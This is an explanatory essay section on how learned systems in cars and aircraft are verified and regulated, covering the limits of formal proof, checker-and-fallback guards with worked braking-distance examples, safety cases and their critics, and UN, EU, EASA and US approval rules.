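Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if inputs are restricted only by length, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten fragments, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. Proof becomes feasible only if engineers can describe the permitted inputs with a compact rule, which is rarely possible for ordinary conversation.

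### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a car or an aircraft applies to a mathematical description of it. If the description is wrong, the machine can crash even though the proof is correct. For example, Bak and Tran's speed-limited proof would not apply to an intruder aircraft that turned.

Two of the competition's problem sets show how this happens. In one, verifiers had to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The drone's motion came from a second small network, trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the result holds for that approximation. In the other, the network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can define the set of all images a real camera might record, so the researchers attached a network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that vary the scene. Nine tools settled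 all 60 questions, but their answers cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway with glare from a low sun.

A proof applies to a model of the system, so the gap between simulation and reality remains as a gap between the model and reality. Proof is still useful because it replaces a vague worry about untested inputs with specific assumptions that engineers can test, but someone has to measure how often those assumptions fail.

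### Guards that take over

Engineers can avoid proving anything about a large learned system if a simpler system can overrule it. The learned system proposes an action, a checker tests whether that action is safe, and a fallback controller takes over if it is not. Salako and Muhammad call this a doer/checker/fallback structure. Only the checker and the fallback need to be simple enough to verify. ACAS Xu is a guard of this kind, and its failures show that the guard itself needs to be verified.

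Suppose a guard must stop a car from hitting a stationary obstacle. The car travels at speed v, the brakes start to act after a delay τ, and they then slow the car at a rate a. The guard must brake before the distance to the obstacle falls to

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 3 metres before braking begins and 18.75 metres while braking, or about 22 metres in total. The car will stop in time if the guard triggers the brakes at that distance, however badly the learned driver behaves.

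The guarantee depends on every number in the formula. If a wet road halves the braking rate to 3 m/s², the car needs 40.5 metres to stop. A guard that assumed 6 m/s² would start braking 22 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 24 mph. Engineers must therefore establish the worst braking rate the car will meet, the longest delay and the largest error in measured distance. Allowing for all these worst cases makes the car brake early and often, which is tiresome for passengers and may cause rear-end collisions.

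With moving obstacles, the guarantee depends on assumptions about how other people behave. If a car ahead is also travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it will cover at least 14 metres while stopping, so a gap of about 8 metres is enough. If that car hits a stationary lorry, it will stop much sooner and the guarantee no longer holds.

The guard's most serious weakness is that it depends on perception. If the software does not detect a pedestrian, the guard uses the distance to whatever lies beyond the pedestrian in an otherwise correct formula, and lets the car continue. A guard that uses the same detections as the learned driver will make the same mistake.

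A separate sensor helps only to the extent that its failures are independent of the main system's. Suppose the main system and the guard's own radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will fail once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the main system's misses happen in conditions that also defeat the radar, both will fail once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

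Measuring how well a guard works on the road is also difficult. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after the guard brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, so the evidence again depends on a simulator.

Finally, the fallback must put the system in a safe state. A car in a quiet street can usually stop, but stopping in a fast motorway lane is dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian did so during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk after a crash.

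### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a car is acceptably safe in a certain city, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the guard above, a proof shows that the car stops if the measured distance and the braking rate are right. Track tests support the braking rate. Simulations, corrected by paired real tests, estimate how often the perception system misses a person. After release, monitoring checks that these estimates still hold.

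This structure shows which evidence each conclusion depends on and how doubts add up. If a proof relies on three assumptions and engineers are 99% confident in each, they can justify only 97% confidence in the conclusion, even if the proof has no errors.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo argues that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The company considers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and design, its driving behaviour and its daily operation. It sets criteria for each before release and keeps checking them afterwards. The paper also discusses whether the criteria are sufficient and the methods of measuring them credible, since a car can pass every test and still be unsafe if the tests are badly chosen. It does not include Waymo's evidence, so outsiders cannot use it to check the conclusion.

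UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but does not prescribe a test to pass or a maximum crash rate. Developers must argue that they have dealt with a long list of topics, have someone independent assess the argument, and monitor indicators that would reveal a false assumption. Salako and Muhammad describe how it fits with other standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI.

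### Arguments built to reach a conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually want the product released, and a structured argument can make weak evidence look orderly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its contractors had recently completed a safety case. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and was undermined by a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

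Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Her criticism is persuasive, but it applies to any evidence that a developer selects, including simulated mileage and crash statistics. With a written safety case, critics can at least challenge specific claims.

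The main proposed remedy is to include objections in the safety case itself. Assurance 2.0, a method that Salako and Muhammad cite, requires developers to record and answer defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. If the claim is that a car waits for school buses, one defeater is that a software update may have changed what its software classifies as waiting. Developers would answer this by testing every new release on a set of replayed bus stops. Independent assessors can add defeaters that the developers missed or preferred not to raise. Developers can also state in advance what result would make them withdraw a claim, which makes it harder to explain away bad results later.

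None of these remedies helps with a doubt that nobody has thought of. They work best against known weaknesses that an organisation might otherwise ignore, as Uber did with its unreliable emergency braking.

### What regulators ask for

European and Asian countries that apply UN vehicle rules require approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available to take over. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation describes how quickly a competent driver would react.

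In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation covering automated driving in general and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, physical tests, reports from vehicles in use and an audit of how the company manages safety. UN vehicle regulations take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before the end of 2026.

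The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, so approval has to rest mainly on other evidence.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an approach called learning assurance. Engineers must be able to trace the requirements for conventional aircraft software to its code, but they cannot trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, developers would instead provide evidence that the training data cover the operating domain and that the trained network performs reliably on new data. The guidance does not yet cover reinforcement learning. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications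 in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Neither the guidance nor the notice is binding.

Formal proof could supply some of this evidence. The aerospace company Collins gave the verification competition three networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. According to Ladner and colleagues, seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks. This is a realistic early use of formal proof because the networks are small and meant to help plan maintenance.

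American federal law does not require approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not driving decisions. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls after release, while states such as California issue permits for driverless cars. UL 4600 is voluntary at the federal level. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit to independent assessment.

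The European approach can stop a dangerous car before it reaches the road, while the American one lets evidence from real driving accumulate sooner. Both depend on methods that are still immature. Sifakis complains that public bodies often publish requirements for AI without the technical means to check whether they are met. Approval before sale would have caught Waymo's school-bus fault only if it had covered later software updates.
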